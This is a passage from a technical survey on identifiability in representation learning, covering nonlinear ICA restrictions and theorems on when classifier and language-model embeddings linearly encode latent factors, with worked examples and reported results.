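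Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Modulation Models* that many results on nonlinear ICA, causal factors and experimental perturbations use this subtraction. In their framework, an observed condition *a* determines the distribution of the concepts *c*, and the concepts generate the data. They define the *attribute potential* as the difference log *p*(*c* | *a*) − log *p*(*c* | *a*₀), where *a*₀ is a reference condition. If two models agree on the data in every observed condition, some transformation of the concepts turns one into the other and preserves all these differences. The framework mainly unifies this first step of the proofs, because working out which transformations preserve the differences still requires a separate argument for each kind of model.

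The same differences can determine what happens in conditions nobody has observed. Suppose that a biologist photographs cells with no drug, with drug A and with drug B. If the two drugs' effects on the log density simply add up, then

*p*(*x* | A and B) ∝ *p*(*x* | A) *p*(*x* | B) / *p*(*x* | no drug).

The formula holds for the photographs themselves, because the Jacobian terms cancel. The prediction depends on the assumption that the effects add up, which we can't check from the three observed conditions.

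### Concepts that differ between classes

Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, instead use information about which concepts vary with which classes. They assume that the mixing function is smooth and invertible but do not otherwise restrict its form, and they assume no particular family of distributions. In their example, sharks have the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", while turtles have "shell" and "ocean".

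Their first theorem is about two classes. If a concept belongs to only one class, its recovered version does not depend on any concept of the other class. For sharks and turtles, this separates "shell" from the other three concepts. It also separates "predator" and "sleek body" from "ocean" and "shell", but not from each other. Comparing sharks with a third class that has a sleek body but is not a predator, such as sardines, would separate "predator" from "sleek body".

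If the classes are diverse enough, a second theorem shows that every class-dependent concept can be recovered, up to their order and a one-variable transformation of each. The pairwise result is perhaps more useful, because it still holds for some concepts when the classes are too similar to separate the rest. By contrast, theorems that require a condition on all factors guarantee nothing if one factor violates it. Zheng and colleagues report supporting results on synthetic data and five real datasets.

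The guarantee depends on a sparsity condition, which requires the learned model to use no more links between classes and concepts than the true one. Without it, a model could link every concept to every class, and comparing classes would not separate the concepts. The conditions also involve derivatives with respect to the class variables, which are awkward to define for discrete labels like "shark".

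Finally, the concepts must be independent within each class. Zheng and colleagues suggest that "wings" and "feathers" are related overall but independent once we know the animal is a bird. This is plausible if each concept is either present or absent. But their theory uses continuous concepts, and if these include the size of the wings and the length of the feathers, they will still be correlated among birds.

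## Recovering factors by restricting how they are mixed

A false solution in nonlinear ICA scrambles the factors with some map *m* that keeps them independent, and compensates by replacing the mixing function *g* with *g*∘*m*⁻¹. Researchers can exclude *m* by using extra information about the factors, such as time segments, labels or paired examples. Without such information, they can restrict *g* instead. If *g* belongs to some class of functions and *g*∘*m*⁻¹ does not, a method that searches only that class cannot return the false solution. Linear ICA does this by restricting *g* to invertible matrices. The class must exclude the false solutions but still contain realistic mixing functions.

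Most restrictions apply to the Jacobian of *g*, which has one column per factor. Each column gives the change in every observed variable when that factor increases slightly. For the ball program, one column is a picture of what changes as the ball moves right, and the other of what changes as it turns redder.

### Preserving angles

A map is angle-preserving, or *conformal*, if the columns of its Jacobian are perpendicular and equally long at every point. On a small scale, such a map only rotates, reflects and enlarges. In two dimensions there are many of them, such as (*s*₁² − *s*₂², 2*s*₁*s*₂), with columns (2*s*₁, 2*s*₂) and (−2*s*₂, 2*s*₁). In three or more dimensions there are very few. Liouville's theorem, from the nineteenth century, allows only

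*g*(*s*) = *b* + *αA*(*s* − *a*)/‖*s* − *a*‖^*ε*, with *ε* equal to 0 or 2,

where *A* is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. With *ε* = 0, the map is linear apart from an offset. With *ε* = 2, it also turns the space inside out around the point *a*.

Buchholz and colleagues used this rigidity to prove that three or more independent factors can be recovered from a conformal mixture if at most one of them is Gaussian. Only their order, signs, offsets and common scale remain unknown. They proved the same for two factors that each vary within a bounded range. Measuring one factor in a different unit breaks the equal-length condition, so they also covered conformal maps combined with a separate rescaling of each factor.

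Liouville's theorem assumes as many observed variables as factors. Pictures have far more observed variables than factors, which allows more kinds of angle-preserving mixing. For example, rolling a flat sheet into a cylinder preserves all angles.

### Perpendicular effects

Gresele and colleagues drop the equal-length condition and require only that the columns be perpendicular. This is the principle behind the IMA method that Leemann and colleagues applied to image embeddings. The requirement is justified by an idea from causal inference, that separate mechanisms in nature are not tuned to one another. If several people talk at a party, the way one voice reaches the microphones should be unrelated to the way another does. Two people standing side by side would violate the condition, because their voices reach every microphone in nearly the same proportions.

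The *IMA contrast* measures how far a map is from meeting the condition:

*C* = average of [ Σ log ‖∂*g*/∂*s*ᵢ‖ − log |det *J*| ].

The determinant is the volume of the box whose edges are the columns. That volume equals the product of the edge lengths only if the edges are perpendicular, so *C* is zero in that case and positive otherwise.

Suppose the factors are an aircraft's distance *r* and bearing *θ*, and we observe its position on a map, (*r* cos *θ*, *r* sin *θ*). The columns are

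∂*g*/∂*r* = (cos *θ*, sin *θ*) and ∂*g*/∂*θ* = (−*r* sin *θ*, *r* cos *θ*).

The inner product of the Jacobian's columns is −*r* cos *θ* sin *θ* + *r* sin *θ* cos *θ* = 0, so they are perpendicular. Their lengths are 1 and *r*, so the map is not conformal. The determinant is *r*, and the contrast is log 1 + log *r* − log *r* = 0.

Replacing the bearing with *v* = *θ* + *r*, wrapped around after a full turn, gives a false solution in which points with the same *v* form a spiral. If *θ* is uniform around the circle, *v* is uniform at every distance, so *r* and *v* are also independent, and independence alone cannot exclude this solution. But at the point (*r*, 0) the columns are now (1, −*r*) and (0, *r*), with an inner product of −*r*². The contrast there is ½ log(1 + *r*²), or 0.35 at *r* = 1, so the perpendicularity condition rules out the spiral.

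Gresele and colleagues proved that the contrast is positive for every Darmois solution if at least two of the observed variables are dependent. If the true map is conformal, it also rules out most solutions that convert the factors to Gaussians, rotate them and convert them back. *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* (2023) gives a similar argument against Darmois solutions for conformal maps. These results exclude particular families of false solutions but do not prove that the true solution is unique.

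Some exceptions exist. If the observed points form a spherically symmetric cloud, then distance from the centre, latitude and longitude are independent and have perpendicular effects, wherever one puts the poles. Buchholz and colleagues regard such cases as too special to matter in general, much like Gaussian factors in linear ICA. They conjecture that a typical map with perpendicular columns is identifiable, but have proved only a local version.

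The local version of the theorem assumes that the map is known near the edge of the factors' range. If the columns of its Jacobian must stay perpendicular, the map cannot change gradually in the interior without changing the distribution of the data, whereas an unrestricted map can, for instance by rotating the points inside a small disc. The theorem therefore excludes false solutions that a gradual change can reach from the true one, but an isolated false solution could exist elsewhere. Requiring the map to preserve volume instead of angles doesn't give even this local guarantee, because rotating the disc preserves volume. For three factors, preserving volume imposes one equation on the Jacobian at each point, while preserving angles (conformality) imposes five.

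Gresele and colleagues tested 1,000 random conformal mixtures of two factors and found that every Darmois solution had a clearly positive contrast. Penalising the contrast during training also improved recovery with five and seven factors. When they mixed the factors with random neural networks instead, the true map violated the condition, and the violation grew with the number of layers. Its contrast was still usually lower than that of the Darmois solution.

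### Sparse links between factors and observations

Another approach restricts which observed variables each factor affects. *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding* (2021) relies on *anchor features*, observed variables that depend on only one factor. In a collection of articles, for example, the word "referee" might depend only on how much an article is about sport. Each factor needs at least two anchors. Under further conditions, two anchors for the same factor have a higher covariance with each other than with other variables, so the covariance matrix can be used to identify the anchors. If the amounts of sport and politics in the articles always increased and decreased together, their anchors would be indistinguishable.

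*On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) requires no anchors. It assumes *structural sparsity*, which means that for each factor, some set of observed variables has only that factor in common. Suppose *x*₁ depends on *s*₁ and *s*₂, *x*₂ on *s*₂ and *s*₃, and *x*₃ on *s*₁ and *s*₃. No variable is an anchor, but *x*₁ and *x*₃ share only *s*₁, *x*₁ and *x*₂ share only *s*₂, and *x*₂ and *x*₃ share only *s*₃. If the factors are also independent, a learned model that is as sparse as possible recovers them up to order and a one-variable transformation of each. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) extends the result to data with more observed variables than factors.

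Sparsity helps because mixing factors usually adds links. The example has six links. If a model replaces *s*₁ with *t* = *s*₁ + *s*₂, then *s*₁ = *t* − *s*₂, so *x*₃ depends on all three of the model's factors and the total rises to seven. But if *x*₁ is a function of *s*₁ + *s*₂, it depends on *t* alone, and the total is again six. The theorems rule out this case by requiring the relative effects of the factors to vary enough from point to point.

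A single factor that affects everything also violates structural sparsity. If a scene has one object on the left, another on the right, and a lamp that lights the whole picture, every pixel that depends on the left object's colour also depends on the lamp. So no set of pixels has that colour as its only shared factor.

*Diverse Dictionary Learning* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker condition that covers this scene. Its method can also single out a factor by comparing what different variables depend on. The left and right pixels both depend on the lamp, but the left pixels also depend on the left object and the right pixels on the right object, so the comparison separates the lamp from the two objects.

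Zheng and colleagues also prove that some factors can still be separated when the condition fails. For any two groups of observed variables, the factors that affect both groups can be separated from those that affect only one, and the factors that affect only the first group from those that affect only the second. If the left object's colour and texture affect the same pixels, they may stay mixed with each other, but not with the lamp. The result doesn't require independence, but it needs a smooth, invertible *g*, enough nonlinearity and a learned model with no more links than the true one.

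The condition is less useful when objects move. A factor counts as linked to a variable if it affects that variable for at least one setting of the factors. Every pixel in the ball's path therefore depends on both the ball's position and its colour, so comparing pixels cannot separate the two.

Zheng and colleagues added a penalty on these links to three types of image generator and tested each on three datasets. The average DCI score rose in eight of the nine cases, but the gain was often small compared with the variation between three training runs. Penalising the hidden coordinates themselves, as a sparse autoencoder does, lowered the score in seven of the nine.

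### Sparse dynamics

Sparsity can also apply to how factors change over time. *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (2021) introduced this principle, and *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) extended it to more general models. This approach combines the two remedies, since it needs a time series or known actions as well as a restriction.

Suppose two balls move independently, so that apart from noise the next position of each depends only on its own current position: *p*₁′ = 0.9*p*₁ and *p*₂′ = 0.5*p*₂. The mixed coordinates *u* = *p*₁ + *p*₂ and *v* = *p*₁ − *p*₂ follow

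*u*′ = 0.7*u* + 0.2*v* and *v*′ = 0.2*u* + 0.7*v*.

The true factors need two links between time steps and the mixed coordinates need four, so a penalty on links favours the true factors. If both coefficients were 0.9, the mixed coordinates would also need only two links, and the penalty could not rule them out.

The 2024 paper gives a criterion for which patterns of links separate every factor. If a pattern doesn't meet it, some factors stay mixed. The theory also assumes that factors do not affect one another within a time step.

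### Scenes as sums of objects

Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, assume that a picture is a sum of separate pictures, one per object:

*x* = *f*₁(*z*₁) + *f*₂(*z*₂) + …,

where *z*₁ lists the factors of the first object, and so on. This excludes scenes in which one object hides another. It also excludes treating the colour and position of a single ball as separate objects, because the colour matters only at the pixels where the ball is.

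Suppose each of two balls has one factor, its height, and a model uses the mixed coordinates *u* and *v*, with *z*₁ = *u* + *v* and *z*₂ = *u* − *v*. An additive decoder must have a zero cross-derivative, but here

∂²*x*/∂*u*∂*v* = *f*₁″(*z*₁) − *f*₂″(*z*₂).

This is zero only if both second derivatives agree at every pixel, and they don't for two balls in different places. Recovery is possible here because *f*₁ and *f*₂ are nonlinear, although nonlinearity is normally an obstacle. If they were linear, both second derivatives would be zero and we couldn't rule out the mixed model.

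The theorem shows that each object's factors can be recovered as a block, even if the objects are statistically dependent, though factors within a block may stay mixed. The exact nonlinearity condition requires a certain set of first and second derivatives to be linearly independent. For two balls that each move in two dimensions, this takes at least ten observed variables, and a small picture has thousands.

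The first version of the theorem is local in a different sense from Buchholz and colleagues' result. Around each point, every learned block depends on a single object, but a block could depend on one ball in some scenes and on the other ball in others. To exclude this, Lachapelle and colleagues assume that the possible scenes form one connected set and that each object's picture determines its factors.

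They trained additive and ordinary decoders on pictures of two balls that moved vertically, leaving out all pictures with both balls in the upper half. The two kinds of decoder reconstructed the training pictures equally well, but a rank-correlation version of the MCC was 0.92 for the additive decoder and 0.71 for the ordinary one. The additive decoder could also generate the missing pictures, because it draws each ball separately and adds the results. For balls that moved in two dimensions, they had to discard pictures in which one ball hid the other.

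### Factors defined by what they change

*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) brings several of these conditions into one framework. It defines factors by how they act on the observed variables and makes almost no assumptions about the factors' distribution.

| Type | What it requires of two factors | What breaks it in pictures |
|---|---|---|
| D | They never change the same pixel | Shadows, reflections, transparency, partial occlusion |
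| M | Neither changes all the pixels that the other changes | An object visible only in its reflection |
| S | Any mixed set of coordinates has more nonzero effects than the true one | Heavy overlap between the affected pixels |
| H₂ | Their effects add up | Partial occlusion, shadows and most reflections |

Type D is the strictest and implies the others. For objects with one factor each, type S can fail only if the objects share more than half of their affected pixels. Matthes and colleagues prove local recovery for each type, with some extra assumptions for M and H₂. They then extend the result to the whole space, mainly by assuming that with any one factor held fixed, the others can still vary continuously between any of their allowed values.

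The framework also explains why IMA needs statistical independence. As with VAEs, perpendicular effects of equal size can stay perpendicular when the factors are rotated.

Optimising Type S directly takes too much computation, so the researchers penalised overlap between the factors' effects instead. On synthetic data, this worked when the factors shared few observed variables. With more overlap, training more often got stuck in a poor solution.

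### Diverse influences

Sparsity is a strong assumption if every factor affects every observed variable at least a little. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (Nguyen and Fu, 2025) allows every factor to affect every variable, but requires the variables to respond in sufficiently different ways. Roughly, each factor must dominate at least one variable that it raises and one that it lowers, which requires at least twice as many observed variables as factors.

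The method fits a model that reconstructs the data and makes the volume of its Jacobian as large as possible. It caps the sum of the absolute values in each row of the Jacobian so that the volume can't grow without limit. Suppose two factors affect four observed variables, the Jacobian's rows are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the cap is 1. The squared volume, det *J*ᵀ*J*, is 4. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees turns the first row into (0.71, 0.71), whose sum exceeds the cap. Shrinking all the rows to fit reduces the squared volume to 1, so maximizing the volume favors the true factors over the rotated ones.

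Nguyen and Fu prove that each factor can be recovered, up to order and a one-variable transformation, without assuming that the factors are independent. In a test with 5 factors and 60 observed variables mixed by neural networks, their method had an MCC of 0.93, compared with 0.76 for a sparsity penalty and 0.72 for the IMA contrast. They built these mixtures to approximately meet their condition. With 3 factors and only 5 observed variables, their method did worse than the sparsity penalty.

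They also simulated the activity of 178 mouse genes controlled by five regulators, using a published network of real interactions. Their method recovered the regulators almost perfectly, while the sparsity penalty reached an MCC of 0.66. In the synthetic tests, they tuned all the methods on data with known factors, which a user would not have.

### Piecewise affine mixing

A network with ReLU activations, a common type, is *piecewise affine*, which means it divides its input space into regions and applies a matrix and an offset in each. *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (2022) uses such a network as the decoder and draws the factors from a mixture of Gaussians. The mixture's components play the role of the segments in time-contrastive learning, but they don't need labels. An ordinary VAE is the special case with one component.

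In regions where only one piece of the decoder produces the data, the data's density is a mixture of Gaussians. The values of such a mixture on any small region determine the whole mixture, including all its components. When two models fit equally well, matching these components between them shows that their factors are related by an affine map.

Wu (2026), in *Beyond ICA*, proves that the decoder and the distribution of the factors are recoverable up to one affine map, even if the decoder is discontinuous or maps several factor values to the same observation. The theorem has three main conditions:

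- No two combinations of a component and a piece produce the same Gaussian.
- Each piece has a boundary in the data where it alone starts or stops contributing.
- No affine map except the identity leaves the mixture unchanged.

Two equally common components that mirror each other break the last condition, because reflection swaps them. The function |*z*| breaks the boundary condition, because both its pieces end at zero. With this function, distributions that really differ can give the same data. For example, a mixture centred on 1 and 3 gives the same data as one centred on −1 and 3, if the variances and weights match.

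An affine map can still mix the factors. To recover them separately, Wu adds a condition that includes independence within each component. Wu shows that randomly chosen parameters almost always satisfy the three main conditions, though for continuous decoders this is partly a conjecture. But nearly symmetric mixtures can require far more data. In a one-dimensional example, the sample size needed to distinguish the true decoder from an alternative grew from 29 to 29,211 as the mixture approached symmetry. The theory also assumes that there are as many observed variables as factors.

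### Local axes without a global model

In *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA*, Cunningham (2026) starts from the probability density of the data and a metric, which is a rule for measuring distances, instead of a global mixing function. A pretrained encoder can supply the metric, in which case the distance between two nearby inputs is measured by how far apart their embeddings are.

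At a chosen point, the method uses shortest paths in different directions as coordinate axes. As in linear ICA, independent coordinates would make the cross-derivatives of the log density zero, so the method computes

*D* = ∇² log *ρ* − Ric/3,

where the first term contains the second derivatives of the log density and the second corrects for curvature. It then rotates the axes until *D* is diagonal. The axes are unique up to order and sign if the diagonal entries all differ.

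This uniqueness does not guarantee that the method recovers the true factors. For a Gaussian in flat space, *D* is the negative inverse of the covariance matrix, so the method returns the PCA axes regardless of what generated the data. The axes are also specific to one point, and the theory does not match them to the axes at other points.

In tests with about 32 factors on four kinds of space, including a sphere and a flat torus, the method had an MCC of 1.00 regardless of the coordinates used for the data. FastICA's MCC ranged from 0.38 to 0.99. Cunningham gave the method the true metric and density, so the tests confirm the mathematics but don't show that the method is useful on real data. Applying it to a typical pretrained encoder would require third derivatives of the network and the density of its inputs, which takes too much computation at present.

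### Checking the restrictions

With raw data, a restriction is easier to refute than to confirm. If no additive decoder can reconstruct a set of pictures, their factors don't combine additively. If one can, the pictures have some additive description, but the factors a person has in mind may still combine in another way. Checking *g* directly requires knowing the factors, as we do when a rendering program generated the pictures.

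Researchers can test activations in a similar way by changing known concepts one at a time. For additivity, they could take four sentences that combine two tenses with singular and plural subjects, and compute

*x*(past, plural) − *x*(past, singular) − *x*(present, plural) + *x*(present, singular).

The result should be zero if tense and number contribute separately. Such a test needs labels, so we can learn little from it about concepts nobody has thought of.

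The choice of coordinates for the activation space also matters, because some restrictions depend on it.

| Restriction on the map from factors to activations | After a rotation of the activation space | After any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular columns | Still holds | Can fail |
| Sparse dependence | Can fail | Can fail |
| Diverse influences | Can fail | Can fail |
| Additivity | Still holds | Still holds |
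| Piecewise affine with a mixture | Still holds | Still holds |

Sparse dependence is therefore plausible for pixels or genes, where each variable has its own meaning, but hard to justify for activations unless their coordinates are special. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues avoid this problem by using sparsity in how many concepts differ between two activations.

Additivity looks more promising. Bhalla and colleagues model language model activations with the same formula, an additive mixture of manifolds, with a concept in place of each object. But the theorem for additive decoders requires curvature, and a concept stored as a single direction has none. If each concept has one factor, the theorem also requires at least two activation dimensions per concept. A 4,096-dimensional activation could then hold at most 2,048 concepts, which rules out superposition.

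## Why networks trained to predict may encode factors linearly

For text, nobody can inspect the mixing function, so restrictions on it are hard to check. Another group of theorems starts from something anyone can inspect, the last-layer formula that Park and colleagues used for next words. Most classifiers use it too. It gives an output *y* for an input *x* the probability

*p*(*y* | *x*) = exp(*f*(*x*)·*γ*(*y*)) / Σ exp(*f*(*x*)·*γ*(*y*′)),

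where *f*(*x*) is the last-layer embedding, *γ*(*y*) is the output vector for *y*, and the sum runs over all possible outputs *y*′. In a language model, *x* is the text so far and *y* is the next token.

### Two models with the same predictions

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove that this formula leaves very little freedom in the embedding. Suppose that two models, (*f*, *γ*) and (*f*′, *γ*′), have *M*-dimensional embeddings and give every output the same probability for every input. The proof has three steps:

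1. Divide the probability of *y* by that of a reference output *y*₀. The sum in the denominator cancels, and taking logarithms gives *f*(*x*)·(*γ*(*y*) − *γ*(*y*₀)) = *f*′(*x*)·(*γ*′(*y*) − *γ*′(*y*₀)).
2. Collect *M* of these equations and put the difference vectors into the columns of two matrices, *L* and *L*′. Then *L*ᵀ*f*(*x*) = *L*′ᵀ*f*′(*x*).
3. If both matrices are invertible, *f*(*x*) = (*L*ᵀ)⁻¹*L*′ᵀ*f*′(*x*). The matrix in front of *f*′(*x*) is the same for every input, so one linear map turns one model's embeddings into the other's.

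For example, suppose a model with a two-dimensional embedding assigns probabilities to "tea", "coffee" and "water". Let *a* be the log-odds of "tea" against "water", and *b* the log-odds of "coffee" against "water". If the difference vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the embedding has to be (*a*, *b*). If they are (1, 1) and (0, 1), it has to be (*a* − *b*, *b*). The earlier layers can be arbitrarily nonlinear, but the last embedding is always an unknown linear transformation of the model's log-odds.

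The invertibility requirement in step 3, called the *diversity condition*, requires at least *M* + 1 outputs whose difference vectors span the embedding space. The smallest GPT-2 model has a 768-dimensional embedding and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so the condition is easy to meet. An image classifier with ten classes and a 512-dimensional embedding cannot meet it, because ten classes give only nine independent log-odds and leave the other 503 dimensions unconstrained.

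Roeder and colleagues tested the result with canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which looks for linear combinations of two embeddings that correlate as strongly as possible. The mean correlation is 1 if the embeddings are invertible linear maps of each other. For networks trained on small photographs, the mean correlation rose with network size and the amount of training data. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the last layers were much more similar across models than the three earlier layers they tested. This fits the theory, but the theorem doesn't strictly cover any pair of these models, because their predictions differ and their embeddings have different sizes.

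### Different dimensions and shared linear properties

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to models that have different numbers of dimensions or fail the diversity condition. Suppose a model has a three-dimensional embedding, but all differences between its output vectors lie in a plane. The part of the embedding perpendicular to that plane does not affect predictions, so it can be any function of the text. Two models make the same predictions if and only if an invertible linear map, with a matching one for the output vectors, connects the parts of their embeddings that do affect predictions. These parts must have the same number of dimensions in both models, a number that Marconato and colleagues call the *effective complexity*.

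They then ask which linear properties all models with the same predictions must share. One such property involves adding a question to a text *s*, such as *q* = "Is the text written in English?". Suppose that, in the directions that matter for the answer, the embedding of the text with the question is a matrix times the embedding of the text alone, plus a constant:

*f*(*s*, *q*) = *A*_q *f*(*s*) + *a*_q.

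The log-odds of "yes" against "no" are then a weighted sum of the entries of *f*(*s*) plus a constant, so a linear probe on the text's own embedding can predict the answer. Marconato and colleagues prove that, if the relevant directions lie within the parts that affect predictions, either all models with the same predictions have this property or none do.

Within the part of the space that affects predictions, *γ*(easiest) − *γ*(easy) is parallel to *γ*(luckiest) − *γ*(lucky) exactly when the log-odds of one pair are a fixed multiple of the log-odds of the other after every possible text. Real word pairs are unlikely to meet this condition exactly. In a list of playing cards, for example, the order of the cards affects the odds of "king" against "queen" but should hardly affect those of "man" against "woman".

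If models with the same predictions share a linear property, its cause must lie in those predictions, so these results point to the language rather than the network for an explanation. The theorem doesn't show which concepts have such a property or why. It also doesn't explain why researchers often see parallel word pairs in plots of whole vectors, since large distortions in the irrelevant parts could hide them. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the diversity condition may hold in practice, or that training favours models without such distortions.

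### Agreement is not recovery

Two models can have linearly related embeddings even if neither recovers the factor. Suppose that a classifier has to distinguish two equally common kinds of picture. The ball's horizontal position *p*, measured from the middle, is Gaussian with mean 0 in both kinds, with a standard deviation of 1 in the first and 2 in the second. Given *p*, the log-odds that a picture is of the second kind are 3*p*²/8 − log 2. Any two perfect classifiers with a one-dimensional embedding will therefore have linearly related embeddings, but both embeddings are functions of *p*², so they give the same value to a ball on the left and a ball equally far to the right.

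The theorem of Roeder and colleagues compares *f* with *f*′ and doesn't involve the factors, so a result about the map *h* from factors to embeddings needs a further assumption about how the true log-odds depend on the factors.

### Classes that form clusters on a sphere

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, make such an assumption. They treat the factors as a point *z* on a sphere of radius 1 in *d* dimensions. Each class *c* has a centre *v*_c on the sphere, and the points in that class have a density proportional to exp(*κ* *v*_c·*z*), so they cluster around the centre, more tightly when *κ* is large. If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the true log-odds:

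log *p*(*c* | *x*) − log *p*(*c*₀ | *x*) = *κ*(*v*_c − *v*_c₀)·*z*.

A perfect classifier must match these log-odds with *f*(*x*)·(*γ*(*c*) − *γ*(*c*₀)). This gives the same equations as in Roeder and colleagues' proof, except that the true factors replace the second model's embedding. The embedding is therefore an invertible linear function of *z*. The mixing function only has to be continuous and map different factors to different data. There must also be at least *d* + 1 classes, with centres that don't all lie in one hyperplane.

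Like contrastive nonlinear ICA, the theorem uses an auxiliary variable, here the class label. The factors remain mixed for the same reason that Gaussian factors do when only their means change.

In simulations, Reizinger and colleagues trained classifiers on 1,000 samples and used a linear regression to predict the true factors from the embeddings.

| Dimensions | Classes | Distribution within a class | R² |
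|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | As assumed, *κ* = 10 | 0.998 |
| 5 | 10 | As assumed, *κ* = 10 | 0.975 |
| 20 | 100 | As assumed, *κ* = 10 | 0.821 |
| 5 | 100 | As assumed, *κ* = 50 | 0.655 |
| 5 | 100 | Gaussian | 0.996 |
| 5 | 100 | Laplace | 0.854 |

Recovery was poor for very tight clusters even though they satisfied the assumptions, and almost perfect for Gaussian clusters, which did not.

The team also trained classifiers on DisLib, a set of image collections with known factors, and then predicted the other factors linearly from the embeddings. For a convolutional network trained to name the shape in Shapes3D scenes, the correlation between predicted and true object size was 0.99, compared with 0.21 when predicting from the raw pixels. For the vertical position of an object in photographs of a real robot arm, the correlation was 0.71 from the embeddings and 0.44 from the pixels.

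The theorem doesn't explain these results very well. In dSprites, every shape appears at every position, so the label contains no information about position, and a perfect classifier could discard position entirely. The networks still encoded it almost linearly (a correlation of 0.99, against 0.92 for the pixels). They also had only a few shapes to distinguish, far fewer than the theorem requires for their 512-dimensional embeddings. Their architecture may have preserved position regardless of the training task.

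ImageNet-X is a set of photographs that people labeled with properties such as unusual brightness or texture. Linear probes on two standard image classifiers detected most of these properties significantly better than chance. Some of the properties, including brightness, were also readable from the pixels or an untrained network. One of the classifiers has 2,048 dimensions but only 1,000 classes, so it too falls outside the theorem. The results are good evidence that classifiers encode many properties linearly, but weak evidence that the proof explains why.

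The assumptions fit text even less well. If the next token is the class, the theorem requires all texts that precede a given token to cluster around a single point. Texts that precede "bank" would more plausibly form at least two clusters, one about money and one about rivers. Tokens also differ enormously in frequency, although a constant for each token could correct for that. The theorem also requires the embedding to have the same number of dimensions as the space of factors, which rules out superposition.

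### How a circle can be linear

A circular factor, such as time of week, seems to contradict these theorems because its embeddings lie on a curve, but the contradiction arises only when the factor is described with one number. No continuous function can give every point on a circle a different number. Along either route around the week from Monday to Thursday, the function passes through every value between its values for those two days, so it takes each of them at least twice. Measuring the time of week from 0 to 7 avoids repeats, but the number jumps from 7 back to 0 when a new week begins. If the embedding changes smoothly at that moment, the number can't be a linear function of it.

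The pair (cos *θ*, sin *θ*) has no jump. In two dimensions, the sphere in the theorem of Reizinger and colleagues is a circle, so seven classes with centres spaced evenly around it would be a simple model of the weekdays. The theorem then implies that the embedding is an invertible linear image of the circle, which is an ellipse in a plane. A linear map can therefore recover the factor as a point in the plane, even though the factor's possible values form a curve.

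The theorem about agreement similarly allows one model to place the weekdays on a circle and another with the same predictions to place them on a long ellipse, but neither can place them on a line if both dimensions of the plane affect the predictions. The days must come in the same order around both curves, though their spacing can differ.

The curve may also need more than two dimensions. If some tokens are likely only in a narrow part of the week, their log-odds will contain higher-frequency waves such as cos 2*θ*, which the embedding must also include. Linear recovery then gives a space of waves, much like the one Karkada and colleagues derived for the months.

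Reizinger and colleagues left periodic factors out of their DisLib tests because networks may map them to curved sets. They also mention that their sphere doesn't cover an object's orientation in three dimensions. At best, a method can recover each such factor as a small block of coordinates rather than as a single continuous coordinate.

### Log-probabilities of discrete concepts

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, replace points on a sphere with discrete concepts, such as a text's topic, which may depend on one another in any way. A combination of concept values *c* generates both the text *x* and the next token *y*. Their theorem relates the embedding to the probability of each combination given the text:

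*f*(*x*) ≈ *A* [log *p*(*c* | *x*)] + *b*,

where the square brackets denote a list with one entry for every possible combination.

The derivation starts from Bayes' rule. If the text so far affects the next token only through the concepts, then for every combination *c*

log *p*(*y* | *x*) = log *p*(*c* | *x*) + log *p*(*y* | *c*) − log *p*(*c* | *x*, *y*).

If we average over *c* with weights *p*(*c* | *y*) and subtract the same expression for a reference token *y*₀, we get the log-odds as a sum of the entries log *p*(*c* | *x*), weighted by *p*(*c* | *y*) − *p*(*c* | *y*₀), plus a constant and an error. Under the diversity condition, enough of these equations determine *f*(*x*), as in the proof by Roeder and colleagues.

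If the concepts are also independent of one another given the text, log *p*(*c* | *x*) is a sum with one term per concept, and the embedding is a sum of contributions from each concept. This is close to the additive version of the linear representation hypothesis, but each contribution depends on the concept's probability given the text. For a yes-or-no concept such as whether a text is French, raising the probability from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the log-odds from 2.2 to 4.6, and raising it to 0.999 increases them to 6.9.

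The approach also suggests when discrete concepts should form a circle. If the log-probabilities of the seven weekdays follow a cosine around the true time, they trace out a circle as that time changes. If a text instead identifies the day and makes the other six equally unlikely, the seven possible days give seven points at equal distances from one another rather than a circle.

The result is weaker than linear identifiability because *A* is usually not invertible. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have over a million combinations, and a 4,096-dimensional embedding cannot preserve a separate log-probability for each. The theorem also depends on several conditions.

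| Condition | What it requires | Plausibility for text |
|---|---|---|
| Shared concepts | Given the concepts, the text so far has no further influence on the next token | Reasonable only if "concepts" include details of grammar and wording |
| Diversity | Enough tokens with independent output vectors | Good, given tens of thousands of tokens |
| Approximate invertibility | The text and next token together almost determine all the concepts | Doubtful for intentions or tone that a text leaves open |
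| Similar posteriors | The tokens used in the proof imply nearly the same concept probabilities | Doubtful, since these tokens must also span the embedding space |
| Coverage | Swapping one of these tokens for another barely changes log *p*(*c* \| *x*, *y*) | Very doubtful if it applies to every combination |

Liu and colleagues defend the last two conditions by arguing that only a few concepts generate any one token and that each concept can lead to many different tokens. But taken literally, the coverage condition restricts how much the text can affect the odds between the two tokens. By Bayes' rule, the change it limits is the difference between the tokens' log-odds given *c* and their log-odds given *x*. If this difference is at most *δ* for every *c*, the log-odds can vary by at most 2*δ* between any two texts. The theorem lets *δ* shrink to zero. In that limit, the odds between these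 tokens no longer depend on the text, and neither does the embedding if the output vectors stay fixed.

In their informal explanation, Liu and colleagues restrict the condition to combinations relevant to the text, which might avoid this problem, but their formula covers all combinations. The case for the log-probability relation therefore depends more on tests with real models than on the proof. The relation is also the starting point for Concept Component Analysis, a method for extracting concepts from activations.

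### Gradient descent as a cause of linearity

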